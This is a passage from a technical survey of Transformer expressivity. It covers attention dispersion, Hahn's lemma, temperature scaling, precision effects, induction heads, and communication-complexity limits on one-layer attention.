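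How soon this happens depends on the spread $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues ran Google's open models Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the spread in every head. It averaged 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model, with maxima of 14.78 and 32.74. At a spread of 5.69, the top one of 4,000 positions can get at most 7 per cent of the weight, and only if all the others share the lowest score. At 14.78, it can get up to 99.8 per cent, or 72 per cent if there are a million positions. So a typical head in Gemma 2B could not have singled out one token in that file, but the sharpest heads could.

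Veličković and colleagues suggest that training keeps the spread of scores small because gradients vanish once the weights are sharp. Once a head is sharp enough at the training length, further training does little to lower the losing scores, although they would need to be lower for the head to stay sharp on longer inputs.

### Hahn's lemma

Hahn proved a related limit for the network as a whole. If we exchange one token of the input, other than the last, the vector at the last position changes by at most a constant divided by $n$. The proof needs four premises:

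- The heads use softmax. If all scores lie between $-A$ and $A$, no weight can exceed $e^{2A}/(n-1)$.
- The parameters are the same for every length. Otherwise larger matrices could make $A$ grow with $n$, or extra layers could amplify small differences.
- The position encodings are bounded. Otherwise the vectors, and with them $A$, could grow with $n$.
- The operations at each position are Lipschitz-continuous, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. A feed-forward network with fixed weights has this property, so it can't turn a difference of $1/n$ into a difference of 1.

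The argument goes layer by layer. In the first layer, the exchanged token changes the vector at its own position by a constant amount. Every other position attends to that position with a weight of order $1/n$, so its own vector changes by order $1/n$. In the next layer, each of these positions again receives a change of order $1/n$ from the exchanged token's position. It also receives the changes at all the other positions, but these are each of order $1/n$ and their weights add up to at most 1, so together they contribute another change of order $1/n$. Each further layer therefore multiplies the change by at most a constant factor, and it stays of order $1/n$.

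When $A = 5$, the constant $e^{2A}$ is about 22,000, so the bound doesn't restrict a single attention weight until the sequence has more than 22,000 tokens. Hahn points out that the result is asymptotic and that for any maximum length, some Transformer can get every shorter input right. But the number of layers or heads, or the size of the Transformer's weights, must grow with that maximum.

In a lookup, replacing the token that a head retrieves should change the output by a fixed amount, as it does under average-hard attention. Under Hahn's premises, however, the effect fades as the input gets longer.

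A Transformer may still answer correctly at every length, because a yes-or-no decision only needs the output to fall on the right side of a threshold. Yang and colleagues cite Chiang and Cholak's 2022 softmax Transformer for parity, whose yes and no outputs move closer together as $n$ grows. A shrinking gap is enough for a final answer but not for an intermediate step. If the next module expects 0 or 1 but receives values that differ by $1/n$, it would have to multiply the difference by $n$, which is impossible under the premises. The same problem affects predicted probabilities. Hahn proved that on parity, a softmax Transformer's next-symbol predictions become no better than chance as the input grows.

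### Four ways around the lemma

According to Yang and colleagues, each known remedy drops one of Hahn's premises.

**Lowering the temperature with length** makes the scores grow while the parameters stay fixed. If the temperature is $1/(s \log n)$ for some constant $s$, the factor $e^{2A}$ in the bound becomes $e^{2As\log n} = n^{2As}$. When $2As$ exceeds 1, this factor outweighs the $1/n$ factor, and a single token can again have an effect that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

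**Unbounded position encodings** can achieve the same thing at a fixed temperature. If one coordinate of the encoding is $n$, a query can contain that $n$ in place of a 1, which multiplies its scores by $n$. The model then has to store large numbers accurately.

Layer normalisation is not Lipschitz-continuous in its original form. It turns the vector $(\delta, -\delta)$ into $(1, -1)$ for any positive $\delta$, and $(-\delta, \delta)$ into $(-1, 1)$, so it can restore a difference of $1/n$ to full size in one step. Practical implementations add a small constant, often $10^{-5}$, to the variance before dividing. With this constant, no difference can grow by more than a factor of about 316 in one step, and Hahn's lemma applies again.

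**Rounding** replaces a slightly wrong number with the nearest allowed one. It is a step function, so it is not Lipschitz-continuous either. The model has to carry it out with a feed-forward network, however, and Yang and colleagues proved that a network with $\ell$ layers of width $m$ can round to $p$ bits only if

$$(2m)^{\ell} \ge 2^{p}.$$

Numbering a million positions takes 20 bits. To round these positions exactly, a single layer would need a width of at least 524,288, while four layers would need a width of at least 16 each. The network must therefore grow with the sequence length.

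Rounding to 0 or 1 is much cheaper when the error is already small. The function

$$f(x) = 2\max\!\left(0,\, x - \tfrac14\right) - 2\max\!\left(0,\, x - \tfrac34\right)$$

sends everything up to 1/4 to 0 and everything from 3/4 upwards to 1, and two hidden units can compute it. It can't rescue a difference of $1/n$, but it can clean up after a head that is sharp enough.

### How low the temperature must be

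Yang and colleagues combined this clean-up step with a temperature that falls as the sequence length $n$ grows. They proved that softmax attention with temperature $1/n$ can simulate any masked unique-hard Transformer, using the same parameters for all lengths. The position encodings only need to include $i/n$ and an alternating sign.

The temperature has to be so low because of ties. If matching positions score 1 and the others 0, the tie-breaking term $j/(2n)$ selects the latest match, but by a margin as small as $1/(2n)$. If we multiply all scores by $2gn$, a position $d$ steps from the winner scores at least $gd$ below it, so the bound of $4e^{-g}$ applies. With $g = 3$ and values of 0 or 1, the error is below 0.2, and the feed-forward network removes it, so the next layer starts with exact values.

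The final length is not available while a language model generates text, so the construction instead uses the term $-1/j$, with a temperature of $1/i^2$ at position $i$.

Yang and colleagues argue from Hahn's lemma that the factor $n$ is the best one can expect. For a single head in the first layer, there is also a direct argument. Suppose the head must give the latest match at least three quarters of the weight. If positions 1 to $j$ all match, the exponential of the score at $j$ must be at least three times the sum of the exponentials at earlier positions. This must hold for every $j$, so the sum of the exponentials grows at least fourfold with each position, and the scores must cover a range of about $1.4n$.

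More layers can remove the need for such large scores. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) describes a Transformer that finds the latest match by binary search, using a number of layers proportional to $\log n$. Each step compares scores that are well separated, so the scores don't have to grow in proportion to $n$.

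Average-hard attention needs a different analysis, because its outputs are averages that can take many values. Let $\gamma(n)$ be the smallest gap that occurs in any head on any input of length $n$, and $x_{\max}(n)$ the largest number in the input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). Yang and colleagues proved that softmax with the same parameters comes as close as $1/n^c$, for any chosen $c$, at some temperature $\tau(n)$ with

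$$\frac{1}{\tau(n)} = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma(n)} \log \frac{n\,x_{\max}(n)}{\gamma(n)}\right).$$

For bounded inputs and a constant gap, the scores only have to grow by a factor of order $\log n$. If the gap shrinks as $1/n^2$, the factor is of order $n^2 \log n$. The gap therefore matters far more than the length itself. Yang and colleagues list published constructions with gaps of $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and $1/n^3$.

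### How errors pass from layer to layer

The theorem for average-hard attention has to track errors through the whole network, since there is no finite set of correct values to round to. If every input vector of a layer is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, Yang and colleagues bound the error of its output by

$$K x_{\max}\left(n\,e^{-\gamma/\tau} + \frac{x_{\max}}{\tau}\,\varepsilon\right),$$

where $K$ depends on the width and weights of the network but not on $n$.

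The term $n e^{-\gamma/\tau}$ is the new error from using softmax instead of hard attention. The other term is the old error, which slightly shifts the queries and keys and therefore the scores. Dividing the scores by $\tau$ magnifies that shift, so lowering the temperature reduces the new error but amplifies the old one.

With $K = x_{\max} = \gamma = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, a temperature of 0.1 adds a new error of 0.045 in each layer and multiplies the old error by 10. After three layers the bound is $0.045 \cdot (1 + 10 + 100) \approx 5$, which is too large to guarantee anything. At a temperature of 0.05, the new error is 0.000002 and the multiplier is 20, so the bound after three layers is about 0.0009. Lowering the temperature eventually shrinks the bound because the new error falls exponentially in $1/\tau$, while the amplification grows only as a power of $1/\tau$. But that power increases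 with the number of layers, and the constant hidden in the theorem grows exponentially with depth.

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid the accumulation by using only $-1$, 0 and 1 as activations. After each attention layer, a feed-forward network rounds every number within 1/4 of one of these values to that value. More possible values would require a larger network, so the method does not suit constructions that store whole position numbers in one coordinate.

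### Experiments with sharper attention

To see dispersion in training, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and predict one of its features. The training sets had at most 16 items. They then tested larger sets, with values from the same distribution, and averaged the accuracy over ten training runs:

| Items in the set | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
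|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 89.7% | 70.1% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 89.9% | 72.5% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

The proposed remedy, adaptive temperature, measures how spread out a head's weights are and, if they are too flat, lowers the temperature using a fitted formula. It requires no retraining. The gains are small, but statistically significant from 64 items upwards.

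Dispersion is probably only part of the problem here. When scores come from the same distribution, a longer sequence has more competing items and also tends to have a smaller gap between the two highest scores. Lowering the temperature can't help if a wrong item has the highest score, which is why Veličković and colleagues warn against setting a trained model's temperature to zero. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B with adaptive temperature on thirty textbook algorithms, and the model did better than with ordinary fine-tuning on nearly all of them. But they call the method ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

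In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) made the temperature's dependence on length learnable. He gave a language model with 162 million parameters a separate learnable multiplier for each context length from 1 to 1,024. After the model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic function of context length.

Scalable-Softmax therefore multiplies every score by $s \log n$, with a learned $s$ for each head. If all rivals trail by $g$, the winner's weight becomes

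$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-sg}}.$$

As $n$ grows, the winner's weight approaches 1 if the gap is larger than $1/s$ and 0 if it is smaller, so a head can still either select or average. With $s = 0.43$ and a gap of 5, the winner gets 99.96 per cent of the weight among a thousand positions, compared with 13 per cent under ordinary softmax.

Nakanishi trained full models on 419 billion tokens in sequences of 1,024. Scalable-Softmax lowered the training loss by only about 0.008, but it kept the loss low on sequences up to about ten times the training length, while the standard model's loss rose markedly. The Scalable-Softmax model also retrieved a planted fact reasonably accurately at ten times the training length. Switching a standard model to Scalable-Softmax for the last eighth of its training gave almost the same benefit, but switching after training hurt performance on short contexts.

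This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of dispersion. Before the long tests, Nakanishi changed a setting of the position encoding in all models without retraining them. The standard model then got worse even on short contexts, so part of its disadvantage must come from that change. Still, *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) also reports a benefit from Scalable-Softmax, which improved retrieval of a planted passkey beyond the training length with almost every position encoding tested.

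A separate line of theory gives the same logarithm. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model that multiplies the scores by a factor $\beta_n$. If the factor is too small, all tokens collapse to a single direction, and if it is too large, each token attends only to itself. The critical value is $\log n$, which they present as a justification for the length-dependent scaling in the context-extension method YaRN and in the Qwen models. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) describes the critical regime as one where attention concentrates on a bounded number of tokens but still depends on content.

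Other analyses arrived at $(\log n)^{1/2}$ or $(\log n)^2$. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting how many other scores lie within each distance of the highest. If all the others are lower by the same gap, the scores must grow like $\log n$. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, few come close to the highest, and a factor of order $(\log n)^{1/2}$ is enough. Breaking ties by position requires a much larger factor because many scores can lie just below the highest. So no single law can be right for every head, and some models instead let the temperature depend on the query. *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a model for tabular data, discusses this option alongside Scalable-Softmax.

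Even lowering the temperature by a constant factor can help. Ram, Xia and Soatto (*Learning to Focus*, 2025) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on 315 billion tokens with the usual temperature multiplied by 0.4. Its average score on seven language benchmarks was 58.0 per cent, against 55.8 for the standard model and 56.7 for a version that learned a temperature in each layer. After further training on sequences of 32,768 tokens, the sharper model also did better on most long-context tasks. Letting the learned temperature fall too far made results worse, presumably because many heads need to combine several tokens.

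A fixed temperature only delays dispersion, and larger query weights could do the same, so the benefit must come from training. Ram and colleagues also normalise their queries and keys, so the model cannot sharpen its attention by enlarging $W_Q$. An explicit temperature may therefore matter more in their models than in others.

### What finite precision changes

In exact arithmetic a softmax weight is never zero, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero. This rounding can turn softmax into true hard attention, depending on where it happens.

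In a number format with 16 binary digits after the point, anything below about 0.0000076 rounds to zero. With a gap of 12, each rival's exponential is about 0.0000061. If the computer rounds the exponentials before adding them up, the rivals' exponentials become zero and the winner gets a weight of exactly 1, however long the sequence is. If it rounds only the final weights, the winner among a million positions gets a weight of 0.14. The rivals' weights still round to zero, so the head outputs the winner's value multiplied by 0.14.

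Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, proved that softmax attention can reproduce any average-hard Transformer exactly when it uses fixed-point numbers of this kind, with a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. The temperature and other parameters may depend on the sequence length, as long as they are easy to compute. It is an open question whether one fixed set of parameters could work for all lengths.

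Floating-point formats behave differently because they can store very small numbers. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can store numbers as small as about $10^{-38}$, so a rival's exponential rounds to zero only when its score is almost 90 below the top score. But bfloat16 keeps just eight significant bits, so adding 0.003 to an activation of 1 gives 1. Rounding can therefore remove a token's influence entirely once it has shrunk to order $1/n$.

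Brösamle and Eckstein designed their constructions for this kind of rounding. Their scores are at least $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ apart, where $d_k$ grows like $\log n$. Multiplying both queries and keys by $c$ multiplies this gap by $c^2$, so a $c$ of order $(\log n)^{3/4}$ makes the gap grow like $\log n$. They calculate that bfloat16 is enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, whereas earlier constructions that pack positions into single numbers can fail on short contexts even with 32 bits. The drawback is that depth and width must grow with $\log n$.

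They also tested whether higher precision or more layers helps in training. Small Transformers learned to solve Sudokus by writing out the steps of a search. A six-layer model performed poorly when trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens. Switching it from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference, but a model with eight layers performed well.

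## Two lookups in a row, and what one layer cannot do

If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and the word "Marie" comes up again, an induction head can help a language model predict "Curie" by finding the earlier "Marie" and copying the word after it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task as outputting, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of that position's token, or a special symbol if there was no earlier occurrence.

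Matching one token and copying its neighbour is harder for a head than the lookups described so far. Two layers solve this task easily, but a single layer needs to be very large.

### An induction head, step by step

In the example sequence "A B C A", the last position should output B. Each position's vector has three blocks of coordinates. The first holds the position's own token, and the other two are free space that starts at zero.

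In layer 1, a predecessor head copies the token at position $j-1$ into the second block of position $j$. Position 2 now stores both its own token, B, and the token before it, A.

In layer 2, $W_Q$ reads the first block, so the query at position 4 is the code for A. $W_K$ reads the second block, so the key at each position is the code for its predecessor. $W_V$ reads the first block again, and $W_O$ writes the result into the third. With one-hot codes, position 4 computes these scores:

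| Position | Own token | Predecessor, from layer 1 | Score for position 4's query | Retrieved token, from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | none |
| 2 | B | A | 1 | none |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | none |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | B |

Positions 1 to 3 retrieve nothing because their tokens have not occurred before. Like any lookup that may fail, this one needs a marker at the start of the sequence. If we scale the scores to 20 for a match, 10 for the marker and 0 for a mismatch, softmax at position 4 gives position 2 a weight of 99.995 per cent.

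If A had occurred several times, several positions would have A as their predecessor, and a small term that favours later positions would select the latest. The head also handles "A A" correctly. The second A's predecessor is also A, so the second A attends to itself and copies A, the token that followed the earlier A.

The second layer can use what the first head fetched because both write to and read from the residual stream. If layer 1 copies perfectly, the vector at position $j$ becomes $x_j + W_O W_V x_{j-1}$, so the key in layer 2 is

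$$k_j = W_K^{(2)} x_j + W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} x_{j-1}.$$

The key at $j$ now depends on two tokens. In layer 1 it depends only on the token at $j$ and its position, so the B in "A B C A" has the same key as the B in "C B A A", although B follows an A only in the first sequence.

The query comes from the same stream, so it can also depend on an earlier result. For example, a head in layer 1 might fetch a name, and a head in layer 2 might then look up that name. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition. The kind of induction head described above uses K-composition, because the fetched token enters the key.

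*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks are enough for this circuit. The first layer can use relative positions alone, and the second can use contents alone. Three layers with one head each were already known to suffice for matching the last $k$ tokens instead of one, for every $k$, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers.

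### Induction heads in language models

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 in small Transformers without feed-forward networks. In their two-layer models, composition between heads seemed mainly to produce induction heads. In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might underlie in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. Removing the heads weakened this ability, which they measured by how much the prediction loss falls over the course of a text.

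Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the idea on actual tasks with two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. To find the induction heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 tokens four times, choosing the tokens at random so that grammar and meaning could not help. They then measured how strongly each head attended from each token to the tokens that had followed its earlier copies. About 3 per cent of Llama's 1,024 heads had an average attention weight of 0.3 or more on those tokens, and the highest average was 0.98.

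They then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent of heads (about 10 or 30 in Llama) with their average outputs on ordinary text. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. In a milder intervention, they kept the heads but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones.

The models had to label strings as "Foo" or "Bar" after seeing labelled examples. In the letter tasks, "Foo" strings followed a pattern such as "X H X H" (repetition), "V D D D" (recursion) or "X B V B X" (centre-embedding), and "Bar" strings were random. In the word tasks, the labels depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B had these accuracies in per cent, where guessing gives 50:

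| Task | Full model | Top 1% replaced | Random 1% replaced | Top 3% replaced | Top 3%, pattern blocked | Random 3% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, first set | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
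| Word pairs, second set | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 67.2 | 81.1 | 97.7 |

Replacing about 30 heads lowered accuracy on the letter tasks nearly to the level of guessing, and blocking the induction pattern lowered it almost as much. On the word pairs, blocking the pattern caused only a little over half of the loss that replacing the heads did, so these heads probably do something else there too, or the block misses some of the similarities they respond to. The heads had to match kinds of words, not just identical words, because Crosbie and Shutova never showed the model "mango monkey" as an example when the question was "mango shark". On ordinary language tasks, replacing the heads removed most of the benefit of having examples.

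But attention to the right tokens identifies only the second half of the circuit. Crosbie and Shutova note that their score is a proxy and that confirming a true induction head requires tracing the mechanism.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) cut the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output in a small two-layer model with 99.99 per cent accuracy. The second layer still received those heads' results. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so the first layer's heads contribute almost entirely through the second layer.

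*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for heads that gather the context an induction head needs when the next token depends on two or three earlier ones. Zeroing these "context matching" heads made the induction heads attend to the wrong places more often and lowered the model's accuracy. Zeroing the same number of other heads did much less harm, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B almost none. We would expect this if the later heads build their keys or queries from the earlier heads' outputs.

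### Why one layer is not enough

To prove that a small single layer cannot do the same task, Sanford and colleagues turned the task into a problem about two people exchanging messages. Communication complexity is the study of how many bits people must send to solve such problems when each can do unlimited computation.

Alice has $k$ bits $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit $f_{i^*}$. She has to send at least $k$ bits. With fewer, two different bit strings would lead to the same message, and Bob would answer wrongly for one of them if $i^*$ were a position where they differ.

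Now suppose a one-layer Transformer solves the induction task. Alice and Bob can use it to solve their problem by writing the sequence

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \dots e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

together. Bob chooses the $e_i$, putting a question mark at $i^*$ and 0 everywhere else. If Alice has the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob has the number 3, the sequence is "0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?". The last question mark must output the token that followed the earlier one, which is Alice's third bit.

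Bob wants to compute the output at the last position. For one head, it is

$$\frac{S_A + S_B + S_?}{Z_A + Z_B + Z_?},$$

where $S_A$ is the sum of $e^{s_j} v_j$ over Alice's tokens and $Z_A$ is the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over the same tokens. The other terms are the same sums for Bob's tokens and for the final question mark.

The query always comes from a question mark at the last position, so Alice can compute $S_A$ and $Z_A$ without knowing Bob's number. She sends Bob the logarithm of $Z_A$ and her average value $S_A/Z_A$, which consists of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is the head's dimension. Sanford and colleagues show that Bob can compute the head's output to $p$ bits if Alice rounds each number to about $3p$ binary places.

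With $h$ heads, Alice's message therefore has at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. It must contain at least $k$, and the sequence has $n = 2k+1$ tokens, so

$$hmp \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

To do two lookups in a row with one layer, the product of the number of heads, the dimension and the bits of precision must grow in proportion to the sequence length $n$. This holds even for an alphabet of three symbols, and no matter how powerful the operations at each position are. Two layers need only a constant number of heads and dimensions, and a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, so the one-layer size is exponentially larger.

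The proof fails for two layers because Alice's tokens no longer depend only on her input. After layer 1, the token $f_{i^*}$ contains information from Bob, namely that a question mark came before it. Alice can't compute her part of the second layer's sums without that information.

A layer with 32 heads, 128 dimensions per head and 16-bit numbers has $hmp = 65{,}536$. If we ignore the constant, the bound only rules out one-layer solutions for sequences longer than about 131,000 tokens. But training seems to be harder than the bound implies. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023), who had difficulty training one-layer Transformers on a version of the task but succeeded with two layers.

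### Composing two functions

A related limit concerns questions such as "What is the profession of John's mother?", where the answer to one lookup is the key for the next. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) call this function composition in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. The input lists a function $g$ (each person's mother) and a function $f$ (each person's profession), and the position with the query $x$ must output $f(g(x))$.

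If every fact sits in one token, two layers can do this with Q-composition. The first head uses "John" as its query and fetches "Helen", and the second uses "Helen" as its query and fetches "doctor". A single layer has to compute all its scores from the query "John", before "Helen" has been fetched.

Peng and colleagues' proof uses three people. Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$, and Xavier knows $x$ and must find $f(g(x))$. Grace may send Xavier as much as she likes, so we can assume she tells him $g(x)$. Faye cannot hear Grace and doesn't know which value of $f$ Xavier will need. There are $n^n$ functions from $n$ items to $n$ items, so describing $f$ completely takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If Faye sends fewer, Xavier will sometimes be wrong.

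For each head, Faye has to send only her part of the numerator, which is $d$ numbers, and her part of the denominator, which is one. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, one layer therefore cannot compose all functions if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

If the right side exceeds the left by $R$ bits, the layer answers incorrectly with probability at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$ for random functions. With 32 heads, 128 dimensions and 16 bits, the left side is 66,048, so the bound applies above about 5,340 items. At 10,000 items, the layer must get at least 17 per cent of the questions wrong. This lower bound never exceeds one third, but the real error may be much higher. Peng and colleagues note that a softmax average is a very poor way to encode a whole function, whereas their proof allows Faye the best possible code.

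The same bound applies even without $g$, for example when a prompt lists many people's birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", and a single layer must answer at the question mark. The query there doesn't depend on the name "Einstein", so the head cannot use the name to select the matching entry. If the answering position held the name itself, one selection would be enough.

Peng and colleagues present their result as a possible root cause of hallucinations in language models. The theorem does not support this for real models, which have dozens of layers, because a second layer removes the obstacle. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound breaks down for multiple layers, but they suspect that a similar weakness remains, citing examples in which language models failed to compose far smaller functions.

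### Pairs and triples

Attention compares one query with one key at a time, so it is well suited to relations between two tokens. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) shows that it is far less suited to relations among three.

In their task Match2, the input is a list of whole numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and each position must decide whether some number in the list adds up with its own to a multiple of $M$. One head with three dimensions is enough. It places the numbers on a circle with $M$ points, using the queries and keys

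$$q_i = c\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x_i}{M},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi x_i}{M},\; 1\right), \qquad k_j = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x_j}{M},\; -\sin\tfrac{2\pi x_j}{M},\; 0\right).$$

Their dot product is $c\cos(2\pi(x_i+x_j)/M)$, which reaches its maximum $c$ exactly when $x_i + x_j$ is a multiple of $M$. An extra blank token has the key $(0,0,1)$, so it always scores $c$. The blank token has the value 0, and every number has the value 1.

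Take the list 3, 7, 4 with $M = 10$. For the query 3, the cosines are $-0.81$, 1 and $-0.31$, and the blank token ties with the 7. If $c$ is large, each gets about half the weight and the head outputs about 0.5. For the query 4, the cosines are $-0.31$, 0.81 and 0.31, all lower than the blank token's score, so the blank token gets nearly all the weight and the output is close to 0. With one or more matches, the output is about $\beta/(\beta+1)$, where $\beta$ is the number of matches. This is at least one half, so a small feed-forward network can turn the output into yes or no. When $M$ is large, the closest non-match scores only slightly below a match, so $c$ has to grow in proportion to $M^2 \log N$.

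Match3 is the task of determining whether a position's number belongs to a triple that adds up to a multiple of $M$. To do this, a head would have to evaluate two other positions together, but it scores each one separately.

To prove that this is a real obstacle, Sanford and colleagues used another classic problem, in which Alice and Bob each have a set and want to know whether the sets share an item. For sets drawn from $n$ possible items, they must exchange at least $n$ bits. Suppose the items are 2, 3 and 4, and $M = 20$. Alice writes each item she has as itself, and Bob writes each item $i$ he has as $20 - i$. Both write 1 for a missing item. If Alice has 2 and 4 and Bob has 3 and 4, the list is

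$$0,\; 2,\, 1,\, 4,\; 1,\, 17,\, 16,$$

with a 0 in front. If the three numbers must come from different positions, the 0 belongs to a triple exactly when the sets overlap, here because $0 + 4 + 16 = 20$. A single layer that solves Match3 would therefore let Alice and Bob compare their sets by exchanging each head's partial sums. It follows that heads times dimension times precision must grow at least like $N/\log\log N$.

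A second layer solves this restricted version. The first layer checks whether each position has a partner, as in Match2, and the second looks for any position that has one. But the full Match3 has no such shortcut, because the number at the first position can vary and every pair might matter.

Sanford and colleagues conjecture that even deep Transformers must grow in size as a power of $N$. They argue informally that with $D$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, a position can receive information from roughly $mpHD$ of the input numbers. If the members of a single triple are placed at random in the input, hardly any position will receive information from two of them unless $mpHD$ is around $\sqrt N$ or more. This is not a proof, since a network might combine the numbers in a cleverer way.

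Language contains many relations among three words, such as subject, verb and object, and Transformers handle them well. Sanford and colleagues suggest that clues in the text reduce these relations to pairs. For example, if two of the three numbers are always neighbours, one layer can add each pair of neighbours and the next can apply Match2. If all three lie within $K$ positions of each other, a single layer with width of order $K \log N$ can collect the whole neighbourhood and check it.

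### Limits that more precision cannot lift

The communication bounds count bits, so they may not apply to heads with unlimited precision, which could pack any amount of information into a single number. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) counts patterns instead, which gives a limit that holds even with unlimited precision.

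The VC dimension of a family of yes-or-no functions is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. To apply it to a single function, Kozachinskiy and colleagues split the function's arguments into two parts and treat one part as the input and the other as adjustable parameters. The split-VC dimension is the largest VC dimension that any such split gives.

Given a pointer $i$ and a table $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the problem is to decide whether $q_i = 1$. If we treat the pointer as the input and the table as the parameters, we can produce any labelling of the $n$ pointers by choosing the table's entries, so the split-VC dimension is at least $n$. Function composition contains this problem, since $g$ provides the pointer and $f$ the table.

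A small attention layer cannot match this variety. Each of the two parts of the input affects a head's output only through the sums it contributes to the numerator and the denominator. If we treat one part's sums as inputs and the other's as parameters, there are only $H(d+1)$ parameters, and the feed-forward network performs a limited number of operations on them. The VC dimension of the resulting family of functions is at most a power of the layer's size. So the number of heads, the width or the feed-forward network must grow at least as a power of $n$, even if every number has infinitely many digits.

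The same argument covers Match3 and the composition of two relations, as in "Do these two researchers have a co-author in common?". Kozachinskiy and colleagues see no obvious way to compose relations with any constant number of layers, although this is possible for functions. Their bound is weaker than the communication bounds in one respect, because it applies only when the feed-forward network is limited in size, while the communication bounds hold for any computation at a single position.

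*Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa et al., 2026) gives a result that holds at any width and any precision. It concerns the endpoint selection problem, where the input is a pair of tokens followed by a selector (1 or 2) and a fixed query token #. The output at # must be the first token if the selector is 1 and the second if it is 2. For example, "a b 2 #" gives b, and "b a 2 #" gives a. The allowed token pairs are the arrows of a directed graph.

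One head cannot do this if both "a b" and "b a" are allowed. The query is always the same, so each token contributes a fixed amount to the head's weighted sum, apart from the common denominator. Let $P$ be how far the tokens other than the selector push the output towards a rather than b when the order is "a b", and $Q$ the same quantity for "b a". Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the pushes from the two selectors. The denominator is positive and does not affect which answer wins, so the head must satisfy

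$$P + S_1 > 0, \qquad P + S_2 < 0, \qquad Q + S_1 < 0, \qquad Q + S_2 > 0.$$

The first two conditions require $S_1 > S_2$, and the last two require $S_1 < S_2$, so no vectors of any dimension can satisfy all four. Tesfaye and colleagues extend the contradiction to graphs with a cycle of any length and to a two-hop version of the induction task.

If the graph has no cycle, one head is enough, because we can number the tokens so that every arrow points from a lower to a higher number. Selector 1 then gives higher scores to lower numbers, selector 2 gives higher scores to higher numbers, and the head doesn't need the order in which the tokens appear. On a graph with cycles, the lowest possible error depends on the smallest number of arrows we must remove to break every cycle. When every pair of tokens may appear in both orders, the best single head is correct 75 per cent of the time.

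Two heads with a width of five solve the problem on every graph. One head gives more weight to the first token and the other to the second. The selector receives almost no weight in the head that prioritises the token it selects, which leaves more weight for that token. In one of the paper's constructions, for example, selector 2 gives combined weights of about 0.69 for the first token and 0.75 for the second. This works because the two heads have separate denominators, while a single head's denominator only rescales its answer.

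However, the theorem describes a simplified Transformer with one layer, no feed-forward network, no residual connection and a linear read-out that picks the answer. The four conditions resemble the exclusive-or function, which a linear rule cannot compute but a tiny feed-forward network can. In experiments, Tesfaye and colleagues found that one head with a small feed-forward network solved the problem with about as many parameters as two heads with no feed-forward network. The theorem therefore limits what a single weighted average can express, and this limit does not apply to full Transformer layers.

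### Scoring pairs of positions

Match3 suggests a more direct remedy, which is to let a head score pairs of positions. In third-order attention, which Sanford and colleagues introduced for this purpose, position $i$ gives every pair $(j, l)$ the score

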